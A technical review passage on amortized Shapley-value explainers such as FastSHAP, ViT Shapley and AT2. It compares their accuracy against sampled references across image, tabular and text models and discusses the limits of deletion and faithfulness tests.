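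Training on too few inputs is a more serious problem. Zhang and colleagues trained SimSHAP on parts of the Iris data, a table of flower measurements. Its average distance from the reference was 0.577 with five flowers, 0.144 with 20 and 0.033 with all 120. They attribute the poor result with five flowers to the network learning the noise in the labels. But the algorithm they describe draws new subsets at every step, so the noise for each flower should average out during training. The error may instead come from having too few flowers to generalize from.

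Better samplers would make each label more accurate for the same computation. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) reports new estimators with errors often several orders of magnitude smaller than those of other methods on tables with fewer than 30 features. Anyone using their estimates as labels would want to know the bias as well as the total error, given what happened with SGD-Shapley. Some researchers still prefer to spend more computation on accurate labels. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) trained a text explainer on more reliable precomputed estimates, and repeated training runs gave consistent results with only 10% of the data.

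## Does the approach work for text classifiers and language models?

The explainers described so far handle images and tables, where every input has the same number of features. A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the number of tokens varies from text to text. One restaurant review may have 20 and another 400. A text explainer therefore has to output one score per token, however many there are.

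Single words also matter more than single image patches. Hiding "not" in "the food was not good" can flip a classifier's label, while hiding one of 196 patches usually changes little. The contribution of "not" depends on whether "good" is visible, so it can vary a lot between random orders.

Computing Shapley values for text also requires a way to remove words. The common method replaces them with padding tokens, which are normally used to make all texts in a batch equally long. Padding rarely appears in the middle of a sentence during training, so a classifier's output on text with words removed may be unreliable, as it was for image classifiers without fine-tuning. A surrogate model trained on text with words replaced by padding could fix this, but the main study of Shapley explainers for text used ordinary classifiers.

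### KernelSHAP ranks the words differently each time

*Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) explains the predictions of two classifiers built on BERT, a pretrained transformer that turns each token into a vector. One labels Yelp reviews as positive or negative. The other takes a pair of sentences from the MNLI dataset and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

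Yang and colleagues first tested the samplers by explaining 500 texts from each dataset five times, changing only the random seed. They compared the resulting token rankings using rank correlation, which is 1 when two runs put the tokens in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

| Sampler | Yelp: rank correlation between runs | Yelp: top-5 tokens shared | Yelp: seconds per text | MNLI: rank correlation between runs | MNLI: top-5 tokens shared | MNLI: seconds per text |
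|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 samples | 0.04 | 0.43 | 1.9 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.3 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 | 0.16 | 1.09 | 3.5 | 0.24 | 1.79 | 2.0 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 | 0.37 | 2.45 | 33 | 0.52 | 3.19 | 20 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 | 0.63 | 3.73 | 123 | 0.76 | 4.08 | 89 |
| Permutation sampling, 25 orders | 0.84 | 3.41 | 184 | 0.75 | 3.54 | 128 |

With 200 samples, two explanations of the same Yelp review share on average only one of their top five tokens. So the instability affects the words a user would look at, not only the many that hardly matter. Agreement also fell as texts got longer, and was already much lower at 20 tokens. Yang and colleagues suggest that short phrases can decide a label, and that a longer text has more of them than a fixed number of samples can cover.

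For a review of 200 tokens, the 25 orders take about 5,000 model evaluations.

### Low squared error, unstable rankings

The same runs show why squared error is a poor measure of stability. On Yelp, the mean squared difference between two KernelSHAP runs was 0.00 with 25 samples, 0.82 with 200, 0.03 with 2,000 and 0.01 with 8,000. With 25 samples, where the difference was smallest, the two runs had almost no agreement about which words matter.

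The regression inside KernelSHAP probably explains this pattern. With 25 subsets and a hundred or more tokens, many sets of scores fit the data equally well, and regression software commonly returns the set with the smallest values. All the scores are then close to zero, so two runs differ little even if their rankings are unrelated. When the number of subsets is about equal to the number of tokens, the regression has barely enough data for a unique solution, and small changes in the sample produce large changes in the scores, which would explain the jump at 200.

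Yang and colleagues recommend reporting both measures and treat rank correlation as the main one. This matters because most explainers, including theirs, minimize squared error.

### A linear layer on top of BERT

Their explainer runs the text through BERT and applies the same linear layer to every token's vector:

$$\hat\phi_i=W e_i+b$$

Here $e_i$ is the vector for token $i$, and $W$ and $b$ are learned. Because all tokens share one layer, the explainer works on text of any length. BERT computes each vector from the whole text, so the score for "good" can depend on a nearby "not".

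The model is trained by regression onto sampled labels, as in stochastic amortization, but the labels are fairly accurate because each is averaged over 25 random orders. Yang and colleagues took 9,815 labelled texts for MNLI from an existing collection and computed labels for 25,000 Yelp reviews, which takes nearly 1,300 hours of GPU time at the speed in the table. They used 80% of the texts for training and split the rest between validation and testing. About 5,000 Yelp reviews were enough for good accuracy.

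The next table gives each method's rank correlation with the 25-order references.

| Method | MNLI | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Permutation sampling, 2 orders | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Permutation sampling, 3 orders | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Permutation sampling, 25 orders (new run) | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| FastSHAP | 0.23 | 0.18 |
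| Explainer | 0.42 | 0.61 |

The explainer is about as accurate as sampling two random orders on MNLI and three on Yelp. It takes under 50 milliseconds per text, compared with about 22 seconds for sampling three orders on Yelp, assuming sampling time grows in proportion to the number of orders. It is therefore much faster than sampling, but its accuracy is modest. The ImageNette explainers matched far longer sampling runs, although those tests measured squared error.

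Noise in the reference values explains only part of the gap. Two independent 25-order runs correlate at 0.75 on MNLI, so a perfect explainer would correlate with either run at only about $\sqrt{0.75}=0.87$. On Yelp the limit is about 0.92. The explainer scores well below both limits.

Yang and colleagues also report that the explainer had the lowest squared error of all the methods, but the Yelp figure can't be right as it stands. A new run of 25 orders had a squared error of 0.0066 against the references. Both runs are noisy, so about half of that, 0.0033, comes from noise in the references. No explainer can have an error below 0.0033 on test texts, but the reported error is 0.0000045, presumably because it was computed on rescaled scores.

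The FastSHAP result is weak evidence about the method. The explainer and classifier had to share one GPU, which left room for only one text per training step, with 32 subsets. Training was unstable and took three days. Yang and colleagues argue that this setup amounts to imitating KernelSHAP with 32 samples. But FastSHAP's average gradient doesn't depend on how many subsets each step uses, so the more likely problem is noise from training on one text at a time.

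### Retraining, new domains and later uses

Each training run gives a different explainer. Yang and colleagues trained several and compared their rankings. The correlation between runs was 0.77 on MNLI and 0.76 on Yelp with all the training data, and 0.45 and 0.40 with a tenth of it. Their threshold for a merely moderate correlation is 0.40, but they call the explainer stable even with the smaller training set. *Beyond Surface Alignment*, a 2026 dissertation that reprints these experiments, repeats the claim.

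On MNLI, the retrained explainers agree much more with each other (0.77) than with the references (0.42). They therefore share most of their error, and averaging several explainers would help little.

To test transfer, Yang and colleagues trained a classifier and its explainer on Yelp and applied both to SST-2, a collection of short texts. The explainer's correlation with the reference values fell from 0.61 to about 0.50. This was still slightly better than KernelSHAP with 100 samples (0.46), and the explainer was more than 90 times faster. They advise against using it on a new domain without checking. This is a mild test, because both datasets are about sentiment and words like "awful" mean much the same in both.

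The explanations were also somewhat useful in later tasks. When Yang and colleagues masked the highest-ranked tokens, accuracy fell faster with the explainer's ranking than with KernelSHAP's at 200 samples, but more slowly than with KernelSHAP's at 2,000. They also used explanation scores as inputs to a calibrator, a small model that adapts the MNLI classifier to a new dataset. Accuracy was 68.0% with the explainer's scores, 67.4% with KernelSHAP's at 2,000 samples and 67.3% with the same score for every word. Real explanations barely beat constant scores, so this test can't show which explanations are better.

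The explainers make serious errors on some texts that don't show up in the average figures. Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024), in *Selective Explanations*, trained the same kind of explainer on labels from 12 orders. In one of their examples, the classifier labelled a lukewarm pizza review negative. The accurate explanation gives weight to "not amazing", but the explainer missed that phrase and highlighted "Better than" instead. Someone checking the classifier would wrongly conclude that it had treated a compliment as a criticism.

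For classifiers, a small network can learn a rough ranking of the words from a few thousand labelled texts. Yang and colleagues expect the method to work for larger language models because it needs only the models' outputs, but they tested only BERT models, and the 2026 dissertation adds no others.

### From a label to a generated answer

A classifier outputs one probability per class, but a generative model outputs text, so one must first decide which number to use as $v(S)$. If one generates and scores a new answer each time a subset is evaluated, random sampling of words gives the same subset different values. Efficiency then fails, because it requires each subset to have the same value throughout the calculation. *llmSHAP* (2025) reports that storing one answer per subset and reusing it restores efficiency but makes the model look less random than it is, while averaging several answers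 reduces the noise without restoring efficiency.

A simpler choice is to fix the answer that the model gave to the full prompt and use that answer's probability given only the visible part of the prompt. This number isn't random, but a second difficulty remains, because parts of the prompt can influence a later sentence through an earlier one. Suppose a model copies "21 yards" from a match report into its first sentence and repeats it in its third. If one removes the report but keeps the first sentence, the third is still likely, so the report seems not to matter. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) addresses this by building a graph of influences among prompt and generated tokens and summing influence along the paths that lead back to the prompt.

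### AT2: learning which attention heads to trust

The closest thing to an amortized explainer for generated text is AT2, which Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, introduced. Every layer of a transformer computes several sets of attention weights side by side, and each set belongs to an attention head. Averaging the weights over all heads gives a good guide to what matters in the prompt for some models and a bad one for others. AT2 instead learns one coefficient $\theta_h$ for each head and scores a source $s_i$ (a token or a sentence of the prompt) by

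$$\tau_i=\sum_h\theta_h\,A_h(s_i)$$

where $A_h(s_i)$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to the source's tokens, averaged over the generated tokens. Training works as follows:

1. Take a prompt and the response that the model wrote.
2. Hide each source with probability one half, using an attention mask, and compute the probability $p$ of the original response. Do this 32 times.
3. For each of the 32 cases, predict the effect by adding up the scores of the visible sources.
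4. Adjust the coefficients to increase the correlation between these predictions and $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 2,000 examples, which takes 64,000 model evaluations in all.

AT2 predicts the effects of ablations (removals), not Shapley values. If each source's score could be chosen freely, the best linear fit would give each source its Banzhaf value, which is the average outcome with the source visible minus the average with it hidden, because every subset is equally likely. The correlation also ignores any constant factor, so AT2's scores are meaningful only relative to each other and don't add up to the change in the output. Like Banzhaf values for image patches, they reflect little of what happens when only a few sources are visible.

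Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini with summarization and question-answering data, using 400 examples from each dataset. They also attributed the answers of DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, to its own intermediate thoughts. They measured how much the response's log-probability dropped after removing the five highest-scoring sources, and how well the scores predicted the ranking of random ablations by their effect. AT2 did about as well as fitting a separate linear model to many ablations of each example, and better than gradients or averaged attention. Coefficients learned from a general instruction dataset worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

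AT2 computes attributions in less than half the time of one forward pass, even when it has to recompute the attention weights. In HotpotQA, each question comes with several passages, most of them irrelevant. Keeping only the passages with the highest AT2 scores improved the model's answers more than selecting passages with 32 ablations per question did.

These are strong results for such a small model, but they don't show how close the scores are to Shapley values. The random-ablation measure is nearly the same as the training objective. When a response had several sentences, Cohen-Wang and colleagues attributed each one separately, with the prompt and all earlier sentences as input. Hiding part of the prompt left those earlier sentences unchanged, so the scores don't include the influence the prompt had through them.

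### Other learned explanations

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo et al., 2025) fine-tuned language models to predict whether removing a hint from a multiple-choice question would change a model's answer, and what the new answer would be. A fine-tuned copy of Qwen3-8B got both right for Qwen3-8B in 83% of cases, compared with 58% for Llama-3.1-8B trained on the same task and 9% for Qwen3-8B without this training. A network may learn to explain a model more easily if it starts from that model's weights, which fits ViT Shapley's success in starting from the surrogate. But the predictions are not Shapley values, because each covers only one removal from a complete prompt and one answer token.

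*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) learns scores for a model's internal parts, such as neurons and attention heads. Each training step picks a random number $k$, keeps roughly the $k$ highest-scoring parts unchanged, and replaces the activity of the rest with activity from a different input. It then adjusts the scores so that the model still gives its original answer. This produces one ranking for a whole task rather than a new explanation for each input.

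*TokenShapley* (2025) computes Shapley values for generated tokens without a trained explainer. For each generated token, it uses the model's internal vectors to find the context tokens whose preceding text is most similar to the text before that token, then divides credit among them with a formula for nearest-neighbour prediction. The values describe this lookup more directly than they describe the language model.

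### What a Shapley explainer for long text would need

No one seems to have published a network that predicts Shapley values for free-form generated text. FastSHAP's loss could train one, using the log-probability of a fixed response as the value function. But one run of a classifier gives the values for all classes, whereas each response needs its own runs of the language model. The explainer would also have to take the response as input, since the same prompt can lead to many responses. Estimating training labels by sampling 25 token orders would take about 50,000 runs of the language model for a 2,000-token prompt. Scoring sentences instead of tokens would take far fewer runs.

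Scoring sentences would also make accuracy easy to check on short prompts. A 12-sentence prompt has 4,096 subsets of sentences, so one can compute the exact Shapley values and compare them with an explainer's predictions or AT2's scores.

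## How close do the predictions come to sampled estimates run to convergence?

A prompt of 12 sentences has few enough subsets to compute Shapley values exactly, but an image of 196 patches has too many. Researchers therefore compare an explainer's output with a sampled estimate run so long that they treat it as the true Shapley values. They usually report how many model evaluations a sampler needs to get as close to this estimate as the explainer gets in one forward pass.

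### Making a reference

To compute reference Shapley values for one input and class, researchers fix the value function and run a sampler, tracking the estimates and their standard errors. Covert and Lee's stopping rule for KernelSHAP divides the largest standard error of any feature by the gap between the highest and lowest estimates, and ends the run when this ratio falls below a threshold $t$.

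If $t=0.1$ and the patch scores of an image range from −0.01 to 0.05, the run can stop while the least certain patch still has a standard error of 0.006. The scores of the 196 patches add up to at most 1, so they average about 0.005 or less. Such a reference identifies the top patches well, but its ranking of the many patches with small scores is partly noise.

Noise in the reference hardly affects a distance-based equivalence between the explainer and a separate sampling run, because it adds the same expected amount to both squared distances. But if the run being tested is the first part of the reference run, the two share some of their errors and the sampler looks more accurate than it is. Either way, even a perfect explainer can't correlate fully with a noisy reference.

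Exact Shapley values can be computed for some small networks. *Verified SHAP* (2026) introduces a method that computes marginal Shapley values for neural networks on tabular data, either exactly or within proven bounds. On three datasets with known exact values, neither KernelSHAP nor a newer sampler, TreeMSR, could match the method's accuracy with the available memory, although KernelSHAP ran for two to six minutes at the largest feasible sample sizes.

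A comparison with a converged reference measures only the explainer's error, not the surrogate's, because the explainer and the reference use the same surrogate. In the spam game, suppose the surrogate wrongly outputs 0.3 instead of 0.1 when it gets word 2 without word 1. Its Shapley values are then 0.3, 0.4 and 0, while the correct ones are 0.4, 0.3 and 0. An explainer that outputs 0.3, 0.4 and 0 has no error against the converged reference, but it ranks the first two words in the wrong order.

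### FastSHAP on four tables

Jethani and colleagues tested FastSHAP on four tabular datasets: census data with 12 features, bankruptcy data with 96, bank marketing data with 17, and news data with 60. The bank marketing label records whether a customer opened a term deposit, and the news label records whether an article got more than the median number of shares. The researchers set aside a tenth of each dataset for testing, so the test rows resemble the training rows. They ran KernelSHAP to convergence to get the reference values, but they do not say how they decided that a run had converged.

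The table shows how many model evaluations each sampler needed to match FastSHAP on the news, census and bankruptcy data.

| Sampler | Evaluations to match FastSHAP |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1,200–2,000 |
| KernelSHAP with paired subsets | 250–1,000 |
| Permutation sampling | 300–1,000 |
| Antithetical permutation sampling | 200–500 |

Antithetical permutation sampling draws each random order together with its reverse. In the spam game, the order 1, 2, 3 gives the words 0.2, 0.5 and 0, and the reverse order gives 0.6, 0.1 and 0. Their averages, 0.4, 0.3 and 0, are the exact Shapley values. The average is exact whenever features interact only in pairs, because each feature of a pair comes first in one of the two orders.

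On the bankruptcy data, sampling one feature order takes 95 model evaluations, and sampling an order with its reverse takes 190. FastSHAP is therefore only about as accurate there as an estimate from one to two and a half such pairs, which is a small sample.

On the census data, computing the exact answer from all $2^{12}$ subsets takes only 4,096 evaluations. KernelSHAP draws subsets with replacement, and its weights favour the smallest and largest ones. In 2,000 draws, it would evaluate each single-feature subset about 30 times and reach only about 900 different subsets. Reusing stored results would more than halve the number of evaluations.

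The errors are small in absolute terms. In the most accurate version of FastSHAP, the absolute errors add up to 0.086 per census explanation and 0.244 per bankruptcy explanation, or about 0.007 and 0.0025 per feature. But if the 96 bankruptcy features share a change in probability of 0.5, the average Shapley value is only about 0.005, so an error of 0.0025 is large for a typical feature, though it matters little for a dominant one.

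### The same test under three removal rules

A surrogate might make the explainer's task easier, because its outputs vary smoothly and it never has to process unrealistic inputs. To test this, Jethani and colleagues trained explainers on the marketing data with three value functions: the surrogate, marginal removal, and a baseline that fills in the mean for continuous features and the most common value for the others. They made a separate converged reference for each value function.

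FastSHAP's advantage was about the same under all three feature-removal rules. The samplers needed at least 200 evaluations to match it, and in some cases nearly 1,000. Marginal and baseline removal involve no surrogate, so in those two tests comparing with the reference measures the whole error relative to the rule. The tests cover one dataset with 17 features, and they show that an explainer can learn each kind of value, but not that the three kinds agree.

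### Evaluations are not seconds

Jethani and colleagues report that, on tabular data, FastSHAP is at least 600 times faster than KernelSHAP and 200 times faster than the best sampler. Both figures are based on model evaluations, and the paper gives run times only for its image experiments. The 600 must come from the marketing data, since KernelSHAP needed at least 1,200 evaluations on the other three datasets.

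The ratio could be smaller when measured in seconds, because a graphics card can process hundreds of masked rows in one batch, so 200 evaluations of a small network take much less than 200 times as long as one. Normalization also adds a run of the surrogate, which is about the same size as the explainer, and counting that run reduces the ratio from 200-fold to roughly 100-fold.

The ratio could also be larger, because KernelSHAP has to solve a regression after drawing its subsets, and under marginal removal each value of $v(S)$ takes many runs of the model.

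### ViT Shapley on a hundred images

For vision transformers, Covert, Kim and Lee compared ViT Shapley with KernelSHAP on 100 randomly chosen ImageNette images. Their references came from KernelSHAP, run until it met Covert and Lee's stopping rule at $t=0.1$. Each reference took between 30 minutes and 2 hours, even with paired sampling. They measured how close the estimates were to the references by Euclidean distance, Pearson correlation and rank correlation.

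KernelSHAP needed about 120,000 evaluations to reach ViT Shapley's accuracy, or about 40,000 with paired sampling. Stochastic amortization, on the same dataset and with the same explainer design, was equivalent to 10,000 to 40,000 samples, which is closer to the paired-sampling figure.

The reference runs used 300,000 to 1.2 million evaluations, which works out to roughly 6 milliseconds each. At that rate, 120,000 evaluations take about 12 minutes and 40,000 take about 4 minutes. ViT Shapley took 10 milliseconds per image, so if both timings come from the same hardware, 120,000 evaluations take about 70,000 times as long as one of its explanations.

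The equivalence is large, but the accuracy is moderate. ViT Shapley's correlation with the reference was nearly 0.8 for the image's true class and averaged nearly 0.7 for the other nine. If 0.8 is a Pearson correlation, the best linear rescaling of the explainer's scores accounts for about 64% of the variation in the reference values among patches. Some of the remainder is noise in the reference, so the correlation with the exact values is probably higher.

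So 120,000 evaluations partly measures how slowly KernelSHAP converges on images.

### What an equivalence depends on

A sampler's expected squared error after $n$ draws is about $c/n$, where $c$ measures how much a single draw varies. An explainer has a fixed squared error $E$. The two match at

$$n^*=\frac{c}{E}$$

so the equivalence grows when the explainer improves and also when the sampler is noisier. In the spam game, a single random order has an expected squared error of 0.08, and the guess (0.35, 0.35, 0) has a squared error of 0.005. The guess is therefore worth 16 random orders. Against antithetical sampling it is worth less than one pair, because one order and its reverse already give the exact answer.

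For the same reason, equivalences aren't comparable across datasets. ViT Shapley isn't necessarily more accurate than FastSHAP just because its equivalence of 120,000 is at least 60 times FastSHAP's 1,200 to 2,000 on tables. The gap may arise only because KernelSHAP's draws vary more with 196 patches than with a few dozen columns.

The explainer's error $E$ is fixed, while a sampler's error keeps falling with more evaluations. A sampler given four times the evaluations it needs to match the explainer gets about twice as close to the true values as the explainer does. For ViT Shapley, this takes about 480,000 evaluations, or 160,000 with paired sampling.

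The choice of measure matters too, because squared error depends mostly on the features with large values. The text explainer in *Beyond Surface Alignment* ranked the tokens only moderately well, although it reportedly had the lowest squared error of all the approximations.

### A repeat on 25 datasets

In 2025, Alkhatib and colleagues compared FastSHAP's predictions with sampled estimates run to convergence on 25 tabular datasets. This seems to be the broadest test of its kind, but it isn't neutral, because they used ViaSHAP, their own rival to FastSHAP, as the model to be explained and ran FastSHAP at its default settings.

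The reference scores for each test row come from running the unbiased version of KernelSHAP to convergence. Rank correlation and $R^2$ measure how well each method's scores agree with them. $R^2$ is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for an explanation no better than giving every feature the average score, and negative for anything worse. The table shows nine of the datasets.

| Dataset | Features | Training rows | FastSHAP rank correlation | FastSHAP $R^2$ | ViaSHAP rank correlation | ViaSHAP $R^2$ |
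|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LHC jets | 16 | 749,075 | 0.971 | 0.997 | 0.974 | 0.998 |
| Higgs | 28 | 88,245 | 0.899 | 0.986 | 0.870 | 0.977 |
| Jannis | 54 | 53,588 | 0.673 | 0.776 | 0.624 | 0.722 |
| Adult census | 14 | 43,957 | 0.893 | 0.853 | 0.931 | 0.952 |
| Bank32nh | 32 | 5,734 | 0.527 | 0.728 | 0.648 | 0.852 |
| Ada Prior | 14 | 2,737 | 0.640 | 0.042 | 0.909 | 0.887 |
| Satellite | 36 | 2,805 | 0.550 | 0.126 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
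| MC1 | 38 | 7,478 | 0.638 | −0.024 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Indian Pines | 220 | 5,852 | 0.204 | −0.615 | 0.553 | 0.333 |

FastSHAP had a higher rank correlation than ViaSHAP on only 4 of the 25 datasets. The median rank correlations were close, at 0.89 for FastSHAP and 0.92 for ViaSHAP, but the methods differed more at the low end of the range. FastSHAP's $R^2$ was below 0.5 on six datasets, all of which had fewer than 8,000 training rows and at least 14 features.

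Ada Prior and Adult come from the same census data and have 14 features each. FastSHAP's $R^2$ was 0.853 on Adult, with about 44,000 training rows, and 0.042 on Ada Prior, with about 2,700. The explained models also differ, so the number of rows may not be the only cause. But a shortage of training data also fits SimSHAP's result when Zhang and colleagues trained it on data from a small number of flowers.

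ViaSHAP has an advantage over FastSHAP in this comparison because its training adjusts the model being explained along with the predicted Shapley values, so it can settle on a model whose values are easy to predict. FastSHAP has to explain a finished model. Still, ViaSHAP's good results on Satellite and MC1 show that a network of modest size can represent the Shapley values of those models. FastSHAP's failure there is probably a training problem, which other settings might fix.

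The spread across rows is more worrying than the averages. On MC1, the standard deviation of $R^2$ was 9.96 for FastSHAP, around a mean of −0.02, and 0.35 for ViaSHAP. Since $R^2$ can't exceed 1, FastSHAP's must have been about −97 or lower on at least one row. Its squared error there was nearly a hundred times what it would have been if every feature had been given the row's average Shapley value. That error may still be small in absolute terms, because even small errors can make $R^2$ very negative when a row's true Shapley values are nearly equal.

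The FastSHAP and ViT Shapley equivalences use an average distance, which would not reveal rows like this. *QuadraSHAP* (2026), which presents a fast method for games whose value is a product of one factor per feature, reports the largest error on any single feature wherever a reference is available. For models too large for a reference, it instead reports how far the scores are from satisfying efficiency. That check can't detect errors in a normalized explainer, because its scores satisfy efficiency even when they are wrong.

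FastSHAP's ranking varies across other comparisons. It was about level with SimSHAP on tabular data and with stochastic amortization on images, but came last in Yang and colleagues' text experiments. Each comparison was run by researchers proposing a competing method. No neutral benchmark from 2025 or 2026 seems to include an amortized Shapley explainer, so it is hard to tell how much of the variation comes from FastSHAP itself and how much from how carefully it was trained.

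## What do tests that remove features say about the explanations?

Comparing an explainer with converged references takes too much computation for routine use on images. Computing one reference for ViT Shapley took at least 300,000 model evaluations, and in the FastSHAP paper Jethani and colleagues called true Shapley values for images computationally infeasible. Both studies rely mainly on tests that hide the patches an explanation ranks highest and measure how much the prediction changes. Hiding all 196 patches one by one in 1,000 images takes about 196,000 evaluations, fewer than computing a single reference takes.

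### How the tests work

The deletion test starts from the whole image, removes patches from most to least important, and records the probability of the explained class after each step. A good ranking makes the probability fall early, so a low average is better. The insertion test starts from an empty image and adds patches in the same order, so a high average is better. In the spam game, the exact Shapley values rank the words 1, 2, 3. Inserting them in that order gives 0, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.7, which average 0.4, and deleting them gives 0.7, 0.1, 0 and 0, which average 0.2. Swapping the first two words makes both averages slightly worse, 0.375 for insertion and 0.225 for deletion.

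Only the order matters in these two tests. Scores of 9, 1 and −5 would get the same results as 0.4, 0.3 and 0.

Sensitivity-n and faithfulness use the scores themselves. Both remove random subsets $S$ and calculate the correlation, across subsets, between the two quantities

$$\sum_{i\in S}\hat\phi_i\qquad\text{and}\qquad v(D)-v(D\setminus S)$$

that is, between the total score of the removed patches and the drop in the prediction. Sensitivity-n uses subsets of one fixed size $n$, and faithfulness mixes all sizes. Doubling every score changes neither result. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change sensitivity-n either, because all the sums rise equally.

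When interpreting the results below, note that an explanation can have high faithfulness even if it gives every patch the same score. Removing more patches usually lowers the prediction more, so any explanation with only positive scores gets a high correlation. In the spam game, the exact Shapley values have a faithfulness of 0.95, and equal scores for all three words, including the useless one, still get 0.86.

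Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) because a classifier trained only on whole images can fail on masked ones, no matter which patches are hidden. ROAR hides the top-ranked patches in all the training and test images, trains a new classifier on the masked training images, and measures how much test accuracy falls. This requires training a new classifier for every explanation method and every level of removal.

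### FastSHAP on photographs

Jethani and colleagues explained 1,000 images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNette for the class the classifier had chosen. They then included or excluded squares of a 14 × 14 grid in order of importance and measured how often a masked model still picked that class, averaged over all levels of removal.

| Method | CIFAR-10 exclusion (lower is better) | CIFAR-10 inclusion (higher is better) | ImageNette exclusion | ImageNette inclusion |
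|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| KernelSHAP on the surrogate | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| KernelSHAP, hidden pixels set to zero | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| GradCAM | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| CXPlain | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

GradCAM, which scores image regions using the gradients at one of the network's inner layers, matched FastSHAP on ImageNette exclusion. When the test measured log-odds instead of accuracy, GradCAM did slightly better, scoring 7.77 to FastSHAP's 7.98 (lower is better), but the confidence intervals overlapped.

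KernelSHAP on the surrogate scored best in the inclusion test on both datasets, although it used its default number of samples and its explanations look noisy. Its lead on CIFAR-10 is large, possibly because these images are only 32 pixels wide before enlargement, so each square covers little more than two original pixels per side. A noisy ranking scatters the first squares across the picture and reveals a coarse version of the whole image, while a smooth ranking reveals one part of the object first. Scatter can't fully explain the gap, because KernelSHAP with zeroed pixels is also noisy and only tied with FastSHAP.

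FastSHAP was the only method to do well on both tests, which Jethani and colleagues take as evidence that its explanations are the most versatile. It also beat most of the other methods when they trained it on a quarter of the ImageNette images, and remained competitive when they used only a tenth. But the table doesn't include a random ranking, so it is hard to tell how close one would come to an inclusion score of 0.79.

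### ViT Shapley on target and other classes

Covert and colleagues included a random ranking when they tested ViT Shapley. They measured insertion, deletion and faithfulness on 1,000 test images per dataset, using the probability of the true class. The MURA images were X-rays that the classifier had labelled abnormal.

| Method | ImageNette insertion | ImageNette deletion | ImageNette faithfulness | MURA insertion | MURA deletion | MURA faithfulness |
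|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Shapley | 0.985 | 0.691 | 0.711 | 0.971 | 0.307 | 0.707 |
| RISE | 0.977 | 0.860 | 0.704 | 0.957 | 0.573 | 0.618 |
| LRP | 0.967 | 0.779 | 0.705 | 0.900 | 0.551 | 0.646 |
| Plain gradients | 0.950 | 0.808 | 0.703 | 0.890 | 0.537 | 0.629 |
| Random order | 0.951 | 0.951 | – | 0.849 | 0.847 | – |

ViT Shapley's lead is clearest on deletion, where lower scores are better, and especially for the X-rays. Insertion on ImageNette hardly separates the methods, because the objects are so large that a random order already scores 0.951. On the Pets photographs, ViT Shapley scored 0.388 on deletion, against 0.466 for the next best method. On insertion it nearly tied with RISE (0.945 and 0.946), which scores a patch by the average prediction over random masks that leave it visible.

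On ImageNette faithfulness, nine of the eleven methods scored within a narrow range, 0.68 to 0.71, probably because of the weakness described above. Several of these methods, including plain gradients and RISE, produce no negative scores, so their sums grow with the number of removed patches however they rank the patches. The results for the nine classes other than the true one are consistent with this explanation. Removing patches usually raises the probability of a wrong class, so positive scores should correlate negatively with the drop in that probability. For these classes, six of the methods scored between −0.67 and −0.69, while ViT Shapley scored 0.672.

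ViT Shapley's advantage on insertion was also much larger for these other classes. Inserting its top patches gave an average probability of 0.093, against 0.023 for RISE and 0.005 for a random order. Deletion is not very informative here, since deleting patches in a random order already lowers the probability to 0.005. MURA is a more useful case, because Covert and colleagues also explained the "abnormal" class for X-rays that the classifier had called normal, which could help a radiologist who suspects that the classifier has missed something. The insertion scores for these explanations were 0.580 for ViT Shapley, 0.406 for RISE and 0.169 for a random order.

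### The same model on both sides of the test

Covert and colleagues used the same surrogate to train the explainer and to make the predictions in all of these tests. For a normalized explainer, the overlap with training is close to complete. Normalized scores add up to $v(D)-v(\varnothing)$, so

$$v(D)-v(D\setminus S)-\sum_{i\in S}\hat\phi_i=-\Big(v(D\setminus S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in D\setminus S}\hat\phi_i\Big)$$

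The left side is the error that keeps faithfulness below a perfect correlation. The bracket on the right is the error that the training loss squares for the complementary subset. Faithfulness is therefore close to the training loss evaluated on new images, except that it weights subset sizes differently and uses a correlation instead of a squared error.

This test is a reasonable check that training worked, but a less reasonable way to rank the explainer against methods that had no access to the surrogate. RISE and leave-one-out (which scores a patch by how much the output drops when only that patch is removed) set hidden pixels to zero. The test used attention masking, so these methods measured the effects of a different kind of removal.

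One experiment suggests that this mismatch affected the results. Covert and colleagues trained a classifier with random masking from the start, so it needed no surrogate, and repeated the tests. ViT Shapley still beat RISE on ImageNette deletion, but its lead shrank from 0.169 to 0.057 (0.736 against 0.793). Because the classifier also changed, the smaller lead may not be due only to removing the mismatch.

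Like a comparison with converged references, these tests also can't detect the surrogate's own mistakes.

### Separate evaluators

Training a second masked model only for testing reduces this problem. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) calls such a model EVAL-X. It learns to predict the label from randomly masked inputs, and the masks don't depend on any explanation. FastSHAP's image tests use an evaluator of this kind, trained to reproduce the classifier's output. Covert and colleagues also tried one for ViT Shapley, and removing the explainer's top patches again reduced accuracy faster than removing those chosen by the other methods tested.

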